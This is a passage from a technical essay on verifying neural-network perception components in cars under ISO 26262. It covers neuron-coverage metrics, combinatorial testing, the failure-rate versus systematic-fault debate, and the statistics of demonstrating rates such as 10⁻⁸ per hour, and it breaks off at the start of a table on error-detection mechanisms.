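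An interface test checks that data enter and leave the unit in the agreed form. Suppose the camera sends colour channels in the order red, green, blue, but the network was trained on images in the order blue, green, red. The array has the right size and every value is in range, but a red traffic light reaches the network as a blue one. The tester therefore needs a few reference images with known outputs as well as format checks.

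Resource usage is easier to test for a feedforward network than for most programs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications whatever the image shows, so a few runs on the target hardware give a good estimate of the execution time. The time taken by the code after the network may vary more. Many object detectors compare their boxes in pairs to remove duplicates, and the number of pairs grows from 45 for ten boxes to 499,500 for 1,000, so the tests should include an image of a very crowded street.

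A back-to-back test in Part 6 compares code with the design model it is based on. Salay and Czarnecki consider this method inapplicable to learned components. That seems too strict, because a team that converts a trained network for the car can run the original and converted versions on the same images without any labels. The survey mentions two tools, DiverGet and DeepEvolution, that search for inputs on which the two versions give different outputs.

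The tester should compare the two versions' decisions as well as their scores. If a detector reports a pedestrian at scores of 0.5 or more, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is tiny, but it stops the detector from reporting the pedestrian. Even with this comparison, the test passes if both versions miss the pedestrian.

### What fault injection can show

For fault injection, Part 6 gives the examples of corrupting variables, altering code and corrupting processor registers. When a tester changes a network's weights at random, the result depends heavily on which bit changes. The neuron from the first example computes the sum 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 = −0.1 and outputs 0. These are the effects of flipping single bits of the weight 0.8, stored as an ordinary 32-bit number:

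| Bit flipped | New weight | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.79999995 | 0 |
| Sign | −0.8 | 0 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 2.7 × 10³⁸ | 2.7 × 10³⁸ |

Even reversing this weight's sign has no effect here, because the sum stays negative. Reversing the other weight's sign would raise the output to 1.9. A tester who injects a few random faults could easily inject only harmless ones.

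The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. If the car stores weights as 8-bit integers in steps of 0.01, the weight 0.8 is stored as 80, and flipping its highest bit gives −48, or −0.48. A single flip can change a weight by at most 1.28, so the enormous value in the last row cannot occur.

Fault injection tests that corrupt a network's memory check whether the damaged network still gives the same answers as the undamaged one. If training left the undamaged network unable to recognise wheelchair users, a damaged copy that also misses them passes the test. These tests therefore provide evidence about the effects of hardware faults, but not about errors the network learned in training.

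Testers can also inject mistakes that developers might make, such as a badly chosen training setting, and check whether their test set exposes them. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) used the CIFAR-10 photographs to create 101 such faulty networks, called mutants. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them. Some of the other 57 may have been harmless, but a carmaker whose tests missed more than half would have good reason to look for better ones.

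### Choosing the test cases

Part 6 highly recommends deriving test cases from the requirements at every ASIL (2018, Table 8). It recommends equivalence classes and boundary values at ASIL A and highly recommends them from ASIL B upwards. It recommends error guessing at every ASIL.

Testers can derive test cases for a network by analysing its requirements, but for perception most of the cases have to come from the data requirements. For example, "Detect pedestrians within 10 metres" gives testers a range of distances, and the data requirements add cases with children, wheelchair users and darkness.

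An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the software should treat alike. In the radar tracker, clusters within the limiting distance of an object form one class and clusters beyond it form another. A single test from each class is very informative, because the same comparison gives the same result for every cluster in the class.

"Adults within 10 metres in daylight" is a class in the requirements, but the network may not treat its members alike. Two photographs of the same adult give different values in almost every neuron. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang et al., 2018) also describes adversarial examples, which are apparently indistinguishable inputs that lead to contradictory decisions. So one successful test does not show that the rest of the class will pass, and the tester has to sample many images from it. If a network misses 1% of the class, a random sample of 300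 images will contain no failures about 5% of the time.

*DeepTest* tries to get around this by assuming that inputs with similar neuron coverage (those that activate similar neurons) belong to one equivalence class. The two-neuron braking network shows why this is risky. Its output is a = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where x₂ is the closing speed. With x₁ = 0.5, both neurons are active at x₂ = 0.1 and at x₂ = 0.9, but the car barely brakes in the first case (a = −0.1) and brakes hard in the second (a = −0.9). Testing the first case would not show whether the car brakes hard enough in the second.

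Boundary values raise a similar problem. A tester can still check a 10-metre boundary in the requirements by placing a simulated pedestrian at 9.9, 10 and 10.1 metres. But the network also has its own decision boundaries, which don't appear in the requirements. A gradient search can find images near them.

Kim and colleagues used such a search to alter the CIFAR-10 test images but kept only changes that left the network's answer the same. The altered images exposed 46 of the 101 mutants, compared with 44 for the originals. This shows that boundary images are useful even when the network classifies them correctly, but a difference of two mutants doesn't show that they are better than the originals.

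Error guessing, in which testers draw on experience of what usually goes wrong, may suit networks better than its "+" (recommended) rating suggests, because testers can list likely causes of failure, such as mannequins, reflections, low sun and people on skateboards, without knowing how the network works.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, automated something close to this. They altered photographs of crowds, for example by changing the brightness or scale, and kept those on which a person detector did much worse. They then altered those images again, assuming that an image that has caused one error may well cause another. This uncovered several thousand failures, and retraining on them improved the detector's average precision on difficult images by 26% to 64% relative to the original score, depending on the kind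 of difficulty.

### One image runs all the code

After testing, the team measures structural coverage (2018, Table 9). Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. The standard highly recommends it at ASIL A and B and recommends it at C and D. Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests take, so full coverage requires tests that make each "if" condition both true and false. The standard recommends it at ASIL A and highly recommends it from B upwards. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes ISO 26262 as requiring statement coverage at ASIL A and a stricter metric, MC/DC, at ASIL D, but the standard only recommends these metrics.

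MC/DC stands for "modified condition/decision coverage". A decision may combine several conditions, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a car brakes if (the gap is short or the closing speed is high) and the car is moving. Two tests are enough for branch coverage, one that brakes and one that does not. MC/DC takes four, following a pattern that Sun and colleagues give for a decision of this form:

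| Test | Short gap | High closing speed | Moving | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the gap, tests 3 and 4 only in the closing speed, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the car is moving. The outcome differs within each pair, so code that omitted one of the conditions would fail at least one test.

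A single test can execute every statement in the C function for one layer, once the function's four mistakes are corrected. The test uses the inputs 1 and 2, the neuron from the first example, and a second neuron with weights 0.3 and 0.6 and no bias. The sums are −0.1 and 1.5, so the test also takes both branches of the ReLU. The ReLU's decision contains a single condition, so full branch coverage is also full MC/DC.

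Almost any photograph does the same for a camera network that repeats this function layer by layer. A team could therefore report 100% on all three metrics at ASIL D after testing a pedestrian detector with one picture of an empty car park. The figures would be correct and would be useful evidence that the inference code contains no untested statements. Like code review results, they would not depend on what the network had learned.

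A team could set a stricter coverage requirement by treating every neuron as a separate condition, as if the programmer had written the network out without loops. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that full MC/DC is then trivial for networks that use tanh, a smooth function with no condition in it, and intractable for networks that use ReLUs.

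### Counting neurons instead of statements

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as an alternative:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t. If one test activates neurons 1 and 2 of a four-neuron network and another activates neurons 2 and 3, neuron coverage is 75%. Unlike statement coverage, neuron coverage depends on the parameters.

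Neuron coverage also depends on the activation threshold, t. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, show a six-neuron example in which the same test covers 67% of the neurons at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75. Across the eight networks they studied, average coverage fell from 86% to 1% between the same two thresholds.

This may explain some conflicting reports of neuron coverage. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100%, and adds that tests with full neuron coverage can still miss some of a network's failures.

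Later metrics are more detailed. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. For example, if a neuron's range is 0 to 10, k is 5 and the tests produce outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5, they reach two of the five sections, or 40%. Another metric counts outputs outside the training range.

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC. In their main version, two test inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if:

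- the earlier neuron switches on or off between the two inputs,
- no other neuron in its layer switches, and
- the later neuron switches.

The intention is to show that the earlier neuron independently affects the later one. Their own worked example shows that it may not. Three neurons feed a later neuron through the weights 2, −7 and 1:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum in the later neuron |
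|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −7 × 2 = −14 |

Neuron 1 and the later neuron both switch off, so the pair counts as covered. Neuron 2 does not count as switching, because Sun and colleagues treat a sum of exactly 0 as "on". But if only neuron 1 had changed, the later neuron's sum would have been 0 and it would have stayed on. It switched off because neuron 2 rose from 0 to 2. Ordinary MC/DC keeps the other conditions fixed, but here only the other neurons' on-off states are fixed, and their values can change freely.

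Sun and colleagues add three criteria, including one for cases where a later neuron switches although no earlier one does. The criteria are demanding because even two layers with 1,000 neurons each contain a million pairs.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The early case for neuron coverage rested largely on adversarial examples. Researchers searched for inputs that raised coverage, and they also found many wrong answers. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that the wrong answers turned up because the researchers were searching for adversarial examples, and that high coverage had little to do with it. They argued that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space that these metrics define, while natural images are very sparse. In their first experiments with natural images, coverage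 did not correlate with the number of wrong answers in a test set.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They took two standard methods of generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They used these modified methods to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for six image classifiers and two steering networks. They calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network for each combination of the eight networks, two methods and four thresholds.

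Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. In one case, the researchers started with 30 correctly recognised images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as "8", so the suite had become a worse test of the other digits.

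The study's design may explain part of the negative result. Requiring a search to activate more neurons restricts how it can look for errors, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. The study is therefore good evidence against raising neuron coverage as a goal in its own right, but weaker evidence about what coverage reveals in a test set collected on the road. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the metric useless.

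The experiment by Pavlitskaya and colleagues is more relevant to cars. They searched for failures of the person detector in two ways, first accepting any altered image that made the detector much worse, then accepting only those that also raised neuron coverage. They tried three coverage metrics and found no evidence that any of them helped make the detector more robust. They also describe an earlier study of 100 image classifiers, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in which networks with high coverage were not necessarily more robust.

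Some results do link neuron coverage to misclassification. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a metric based on paths through the network, replaced some images in a test set with natural images that the network misclassified. Neuron coverage rose as the number of misclassified images increased, even though the set stayed the same size. Misclassified images therefore seem to activate somewhat different neurons. But raising coverage won't necessarily find more of them, because many correctly classified images may raise it too.

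Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Antidote or Placebo?*, though for language models. They expanded a test set with texts that made the models fail and, separately, with texts that had harmless random changes. Both raised coverage, but the failures raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more, so nearly all the gain came from adding new texts of any kind. Using coverage to guide the search for failures produced slightly more of them (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction).

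Ren and colleagues think coverage can measure the diversity of a test set. They compared a varied set of texts with sets made by slightly altering a small part of it, and the metrics ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations. Kim and colleagues dispute this kind of comparison because a set built from a few well-chosen examples can be nearly as diverse as the original. In their experiment with images, sets built from 100 random photographs produced almost the same overall pattern of neuron activity as the full set of 10,000.

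Kim and colleagues also found that a newer metric, Neural Coverage, lacks properties that testers expect. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing can reduce coverage. The metric's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers coverage, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the coverage by up to 10.4%. The metric also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to tell when to stop testing.

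It is also hard to decide what counts as a fault. Most of the experiments above count wrong answers, but *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that many wrong answers usually share a cause. If a network misses 100 wheelchair users in one test set, that set may have revealed only one fault, while a set that produces five different failures may have revealed five.

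Harel-Canada and colleagues note that even for ordinary code, coverage may not correlate with finding defects. But Part 6 also uses code coverage to reveal unintended functions and gaps in the tests. A programmer who finds a line that never runs can read the condition that guards it and either write the missing test or delete the line. With a neuron that never activates, the programmer usually cannot tell which kind of image would activate it or whether the car needs it. Losing this use of coverage is probably more serious than the weak correlations.

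### Covering road conditions instead

A team can instead measure how well its tests cover the situations the car will meet. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue for using such measures alongside structural ones. A list of road conditions stays the same when developers retrain the network, which they do often, but they have to measure structural coverage again each time because it depends on the network.

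Suppose a team describes its test images by five conditions:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Person | Adult, child, wheelchair user, skateboarder, person pushing a bicycle |
| Distance | Under 3 m, 3 to 6 m, 6 to 10 m |
| Visibility | Full, partly hidden, mostly hidden |

There are 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 540 complete combinations. Combinatorial testing usually requires only a subset of these, for example enough that every pair of values appears together at least once. Here there are 128 pairs, such as "fog and wheelchair user", and each image covers ten of them. The team needs at least 20 images, because there are 20 pairs of weather and person and each image can show only one of them.

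Twenty images would be far too few, since one image does not represent its whole class. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* therefore sets a minimum number of images for each combination. If the minimum is 300 for every pair of weather and person, the team needs at least 6,000 images. The team can set higher minimums where the hazard analysis shows greater risk, and leave out combinations that cannot occur. Testing only pairs may still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a child partly hidden in fog.

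This kind of coverage also reveals gaps that a team can fill. If the tests contain no wheelchair users in fog, the team knows what to photograph or simulate. Salay and Czarnecki require that test cases added to improve coverage also meet the data requirements, which would exclude many of the distorted images that a search for neuron coverage produces.

Some evidence links input coverage to faults. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) presents its results as a refutation of Li and colleagues' finding on natural images. However, it compares combinations of values in two sets of data, while Li and colleagues examined coverage inside the network, so both could be right. Kim and colleagues also report that Input Domain Coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. This metric uses a second network to extract features from the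 images, then checks which combinations of features the tests contain.

If a network extracts the features, the team does not have to list them by hand, but the features may not correspond to anything a reviewer can name. A handwritten list, however, covers only what the team thought of. If nobody had included skateboarders in the table above, the team could have reached 100% coverage without testing one.

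## Should a network be assured like software or like hardware with a failure rate?

A trained network will normally get some of its test images wrong, however carefully a team chooses them. Programmers correct a program that fails a test, whereas hardware engineers accept that a few chips in a million will burn out, provided the rate is low enough. ISO 26262 has different rules for these two cases, and engineers disagree about which should apply to a network's errors.

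### Targets for hardware, rigour for software

Part 5 of the standard, on hardware, requires manufacturers to evaluate how random hardware failures could violate a safety goal. According to the chipmaker Infineon, they can either evaluate each possible cause of a violation separately or calculate a single figure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), and compare it with a target. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains that in the standard's 2018 edition, this figure is an average probability of failure per hour over the item's operational life.

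Part 5 proposes failure rates below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL C. Even at the ASIL D rate, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have up to three such failures a year.

Engineers can calculate this figure because random failures have physical causes, such as wear, heat and radiation. A manufacturer can run thousands of identical parts and count how many fail. If a circuit contains 50 parts, each with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the circuit's dangerous failure rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

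A design mistake doesn't fit this calculation. If the designer chose a capacitor with too low a voltage rating, every copy of the circuit has the same fault from the start. Part 5 leaves such faults out of the PMHF and relies on careful development to prevent them, as Part 6 does for all software faults.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, highly recommends probabilistic testing in addition to careful development for validating software at SIL 4, the highest of its four safety integrity levels. It also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

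### What a failed test means

The 2011 edition of Part 6 requires unit tests to demonstrate that a unit achieves its specified functionality (9.4.3). Salay and Czarnecki conclude that each test-set failure is serious at every ASIL and that the team must assess it carefully. They would accept a very low error rate in hardware, because nobody can eliminate random failures, but software developers can eliminate every error on known inputs.

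For a network, this is true but not very useful. Suppose a detector misses ten of 10,000 test pedestrians. A programmer could store those ten images in a list and make the software output "pedestrian" whenever one of them appears. The detector would then pass every test without being any better on the road, because the camera will almost never produce exactly those pixels again.

Retraining on the ten images is more sensible, but they can then no longer serve as test images, and the new network may miss people whom the old one found. Correcting a program usually achieves more. If a programmer fixes a wrong comparison in the radar tracker, the fix also applies to every cluster nobody tested.

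A rule that no test may fail would also reward a team for choosing easy tests. Salay and Czarnecki do not propose so strict a rule. Elsewhere in their report, they say that the safety requirement and its ASIL determine a maximum acceptable error rate, and that the architecture must deal with any errors that training cannot remove. They do not explain how to derive that rate from an ASIL, and Part 6 contains no table for doing so.

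### Disagreement about learned errors

The strongest case for a failure rate comes from *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), written by a working group that includes engineers from Airbus, Renault and Continental. The group argues that learned models are stochastic by nature and therefore have random errors as well as systematic ones. It concludes that Part 6, which addresses only systematic faults, does not in its current form fit learned software. If Part 6 did cover random errors, the group says, a network's specification would have to include an acceptable error rate, as a hardware component's does.

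They would let the network's error rate determine how much development rigour can achieve:

| Network's error rate compared with the acceptable risk | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| Much higher | Add an independent safeguard, because more rigour in development cannot close the gap |
| Similar | Follow the standards and count both learned errors and engineering mistakes |
| Much lower | Follow the existing standards, because engineering mistakes dominate |

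Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) similarly write in *VEDLIoT*, a report on a European project for energy-efficient deep learning, that software faults can no longer be assumed to be purely systematic.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, show how an error rate could enter a safety calculation. Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement, which follows a bell curve for each kind of object. Calling a left object "right" is dangerous. At SIL 1, the system may fail dangerously in at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this budget to the hardware and half to the algorithm:

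0.05 = α + 2γ

Here α is the probability of the dangerous mistake, which the team set at 0.025. The algorithm estimates the mean and spread of the left objects from a sample, and γ is the probability that one of these estimates is off by more than the team allows for. They set γ at 0.0125.

Suppose a sample of 100 left objects has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If these values were exact, the system could call everything above 1.96 "right" and keep α at 0.025. But the sample may be misleading, so the team has to assume a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 1.19, which raises the threshold to about 2.56. The small sample therefore makes the system less accurate on right objects, because those that measure between 1.96 and 2.56 now count as left.

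Braband and Schäbe call this an academic example, because they assume the bell curves are the correct model. Nobody knows an equivalent model for camera images.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) reach a similar practical conclusion without calling the errors random. They classify a learned component's faults as systematic, like those of any other software. But some faults will remain, and a team can estimate how likely something on the road is to trigger them.

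Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures should not be measured as if they were random, because doing so is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the underlying design problem, such as two parallel processes wrongly changing the same variable. The objection extends to machine learning, whose size and complexity make hardware techniques even less suitable.

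This is a good objection to treating a network like a resistor, but it does not remove the need for numbers. Khlaaf's examples rate hazards by severity and likelihood, and one puts a hazard's likelihood between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. To rate a hazard that a pedestrian detector could cause, someone would have to estimate how often the detector makes the relevant mistake.

### Where the chance comes from

Kläs and colleagues are right about a trained network, because it makes the same mistake every time it receives the same image. (A bit flip in memory can change the result, but that is a random hardware failure, which Part 5 already covers.)

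Delseny and colleagues attribute part of the randomness to training, because small differences in the data produce a different network. But this randomness ends when the developers freeze the parameters. It affects which errors the finished network has, just as a programmer's tiredness may affect which bugs a program has. Neither the randomness in training nor the tiredness makes the finished product fail at random.

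On the road, chance lies in the inputs. The probability that a network makes an error on its next input is:

p = Σ D(x) · e(x), summed over all possible inputs x

D(x) is the probability that the car will encounter input x, and D is called the operating distribution. The other factor, e(x), is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it is right. Training determines e, while D depends on where, when and how people drive. Camera noise is also part of D, because two pictures of the same motionless scene differ slightly, and the network may get one right and the other wrong.

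Ordinary software fails in the same way. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes it as a program that is either correct or incorrect, running in an environment that supplies its inputs at random. Neural networks differ in how often they fail. A braking program that failed on one input in 1,000 would go back to its author to be fixed immediately, but a neural network that processes camera images might be very good with that error rate.

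The formula also shows why a network doesn't have a single failure rate. Suppose one pedestrian detector works in two regions (the figures are invented):

| Weather | Share of pedestrians, region A | Share of pedestrians, region B | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 80% | 0.01% |
| Rain | 9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Fog | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| **Overall miss rate** | 0.07% | 0.52% | |

The same network misses more than seven times as many people in region B. A chip's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, and *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) suggests treating a network's operating conditions the way engineers treat temperature. This works for fog if a team has measured the miss rate in fog, but it doesn't work for conditions that nobody has identified. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability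 for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) noted that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software, so a rate measured in one place could not predict the rate in another.

Copies of a network also behave differently from copies of a chip. Suppose two processors each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they have separate housings and power supplies, it is reasonable to assume that they fail independently, so the probability that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. Two copies of a network that receive the same image make the same mistake. If one copy is wrong on one image in 1,000, both are wrong on one in 1,000, and not on one in a million. (Networks that developers deliberately make different may do better.)

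Cars that run the same network also share its errors. A burnt-out chip disables one car, but if a network mistakes the shadow of a certain bridge for a wall, every car running it may brake there in similar light. But one software update can correct the error in all of them.

### Testing for a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour

Suppose a team adopts the ASIL D hardware value as its target for a network's dangerous failures. This is a choice the standard does not make, since Part 5 applies the value only to random hardware failures. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the team needs a test so long that a worse system would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

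e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

For 10⁻⁸ this gives 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure. Braband and Schäbe quote the same figure for SIL 4. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
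| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies being tested, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

They also checked whether a team could save time by extrapolating from the bugs it had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first correction and 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

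Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. To bring the probability of failure in the next hour down to 10⁻⁸, the observer needs about 10⁸ failure-free hours, which is a third of the earlier figure and just as impractical for a test track. A confident observer needs less testing, but only because the conclusion then rests mostly on prior belief. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably last a million, an observer must more or less have believed this already.

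According to the trade-press figure mentioned earlier, Tesla's cars drive the equivalent of 500 years every day, or about 4.4 million hours. At that rate they would accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours in 68 days, so the number of hours is no longer the main obstacle for the largest manufacturers.

However, the hours have to come from a single version of the network. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after any correction, only a long run without failures can restore high confidence, because the correction may have introduced a new fault. Retraining can change every parameter, so the team should restart the count of hours each time it retrains the network.

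The team also has to detect the failures. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the recording may not show whether the car would have braked on its own. If the network already controls customers' cars, the customers bear the risk that the test should have ruled out. A manufacturer can avoid this by running a new network alongside the one in control without letting it control the car, but its decisions then don't affect the traffic, and the team still needs correct answers to compare them with.

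### From frames to hazards

Test results for a camera network usually count errors per image, while safety targets count failures per hour. Butler and Finelli give the conversion for a program that processes K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p:

P(failure within t hours) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ K · t · p

A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour therefore allows an error probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per frame, so a network that gets one frame in 1,000 wrong has an error rate 3.6 billion times too high. To demonstrate the target with 95% confidence, a team would need to test about 10¹³ images without an error.

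This calculation treats successive frames as independent, but they are correlated. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves one metre between frames, so a pedestrian who comes into view at 40 metres appears in about 40 similar frames. If the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

Two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 1% of frames can differ greatly in how likely they are to cause an accident. If one detector's misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability that it misses someone for ten frames in a row, a full second, is 10⁻²⁰. If the other finds 99 people out of 100 in every frame and never finds the hundredth, that probability is 1%.

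Similar frames also make a test less informative. If each pedestrian appears in m frames and ρ measures how closely the results for those frames agree (0 for independent results, 1 for identical ones), a standard statistical correction gives the number of independent images that n frames are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 40 frames per pedestrian and ρ = 0.9, 100,000 frames are equivalent to about 2,800 independent images, little more than the 2,500 pedestrians they show. A team should therefore count pedestrian encounters rather than frames.

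The conversion also mistakenly treats every wrong frame as a dangerous failure. If the network misses a person in a single frame, object-tracking software can usually bridge the tenth-of-a-second gap. Radar may detect the person anyway, or the person may be walking away from the road. Delseny and colleagues class a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false detection, which might cause needless braking, as less severe. A team should therefore set separate rates for the two.

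A better calculation starts from encounters:

hazards per hour = encounters per hour × P(miss, given an encounter) × P(nothing else prevents the hazard, given a miss)

Delseny and colleagues work through the first two factors for a network that fails to recognise one obstacle in 1,000. They assume one obstacle a minute in a city, which gives 0.06 failures per hour, and one an hour in the countryside, which gives 0.001. To reach 10⁻⁸ per hour, the rest of the car would have to prevent harm in all but one of every six million misses in the city and all but one of every 100,000 in the countryside.

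The last factor, the probability that the other safeguards fail in situations where the network has already failed, is easy to underestimate. Fog can hide a person from a camera and also weaken a laser sensor's signal, so the team can't simply use the laser sensor's average failure rate.

### Rates that a team can demonstrate

Testing can still establish more modest rates. In an example by Kläs and colleagues, a network has to recognise stop signs in Germany. The dangerous error is to report with certainty that there is no stop sign when there is one. The permitted probability of this error is 0.002 per sign, and the team wants 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, it may find fewer than 149 such errors. (An error rate of exactly 0.002 would produce 200 on average, and the difference allows for luck.)

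Kläs and colleagues then make deductions for what the test does not cover. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Because nobody can test every situation outside the intended scope, they assume that the network always fails there. Some of the test images also have wrong labels, which could hide errors:

| Assumption | Highest error probability the test may show |
|---|---|
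| Use only within scope, perfect labels | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use outside the scope | 0.0015 |
| 0.05% of use outside the scope and 0.1% wrong labels | 0.0005 |

Under these worst-case assumptions, wrong labels use up half of the permitted errors. If the target were 0.001 instead of 0.002, a labelling error rate of 0.1% would use up all of them, and even a perfect test result could not show that the network meets the target. The scope estimate also relies partly on expert judgement, so the final probability is less objective than it looks.

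If a car passes ten stop signs an hour, an error probability of 0.002 means it misses one every 50 hours. This rate is useful for designing the rest of the system, but it is two million times higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Kaindl and Kramer propose calculating a theoretical upper bound on a network's true error rate from its training results and comparing it with a tolerable hazard rate. They present this as a vision and acknowledge that the bounds for deep networks still differ from measured errors by orders of magnitude. Delseny and colleagues give the example of one classical bound, under which a network with a complexity measure of 100,000 needs about 10¹⁵ training examples to keep the gap between training error and true error below 10⁻⁵.

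They conclude that there is no practical way to link errors on a data set to errors in reality. That seems too pessimistic, because the classical bound applies to data the network has trained on. With a separate test set, 300,000 independent images with no errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10⁻⁵, however complex the network is. This holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images on the road. A team can try to ensure this by sampling from ordinary driving, and has to check again whenever the car's area of use changes.

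The difficulty of proving very low failure rates does little to justify relying on rigour alone, as Part 6 does, because Littlewood and Strigini show that evidence about a development process is also weak. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe networks in ten projects, this is 11/12, leaving an 8% chance that the next network is not safe enough. The same formula applies to conventional software, so they considered it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements where engineers otherwise quantify risk.

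Kläs and colleagues propose requiring the team to show both that the network meets a numerical target and that the team has reduced errors as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose the target allows 20 missed pedestrians in a test of 10,000 encounters, and a network misses 12, nine of whom are carrying open umbrellas. A hardware engineer might stop there because the network meets the target. But the nine misses probably share a cause that the developers can remove by collecting more pictures of people with umbrellas, so they should treat it as a systematic fault and correct it. A network that misses 200 people for no recognisable reason should fail, even if its developers followed every step of the process.

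## Can error detection and redundancy around the network make up for missing verification?

If a team cannot show that a network's error rate is low enough, it can add software around the network that catches errors or limits their effects. Part 6 lists such measures for programmed software in Tables 4 and 5 of the 2011 edition and in notes to requirement 7.4.12 of the 2018 edition.

### What each mechanism can catch

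Salay and Czarnecki went through both tables. Most of these verdicts are theirs, and the examples apply them to a pedestrian detector:

| Mechanism (2011) | Does it work around a network? | Example |
|---|---|---|
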